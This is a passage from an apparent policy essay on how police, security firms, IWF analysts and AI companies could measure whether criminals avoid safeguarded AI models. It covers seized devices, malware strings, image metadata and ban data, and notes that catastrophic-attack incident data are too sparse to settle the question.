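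Police could partly test whether high-risk actors use the default model by recording which models they find on devices seized in fraud and hacking cases. If a safe model had 70% of ordinary users but appeared on only 7% of seized devices, that would suggest criminals were avoiding it. If it appeared on 70% of them, investigators would need to know whether the copies still had their safeguards, because a popular derivative without safeguards would count against the strategy. Police would also have to record the use of hosted services, which leave no model on the device.

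Malware can also show which models attackers use. The code of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, contains the name of the Gemini model it uses, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Security companies could count how often each model appears in such programs before and after the release of a major safe model. This count would miss attackers who use AI only to write their code.

Image files sometimes record which model made them, although offenders can delete this information. Where it survives, IWF analysts could use it to see whether offenders moved away from older, less restricted models when a safer one became popular. AI companies could also share more about the people they ban, to find out how many come back, move to another closed service or disappear. Some who disappear will have switched to open models and others will have stopped, so the companies' data would be most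 useful alongside police records.

Mass killers attack too rarely for incident data to settle the question. If open models added 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophic attack, it would take about 3,000 years without one to rule out an increase that large with 95% confidence (e^(−0.001 × 3,000) ≈ 0.05). Researchers will have to use indirect evidence, such as supervised trials of how much an altered model helps novices and police records of which models people consulted in foiled plots.
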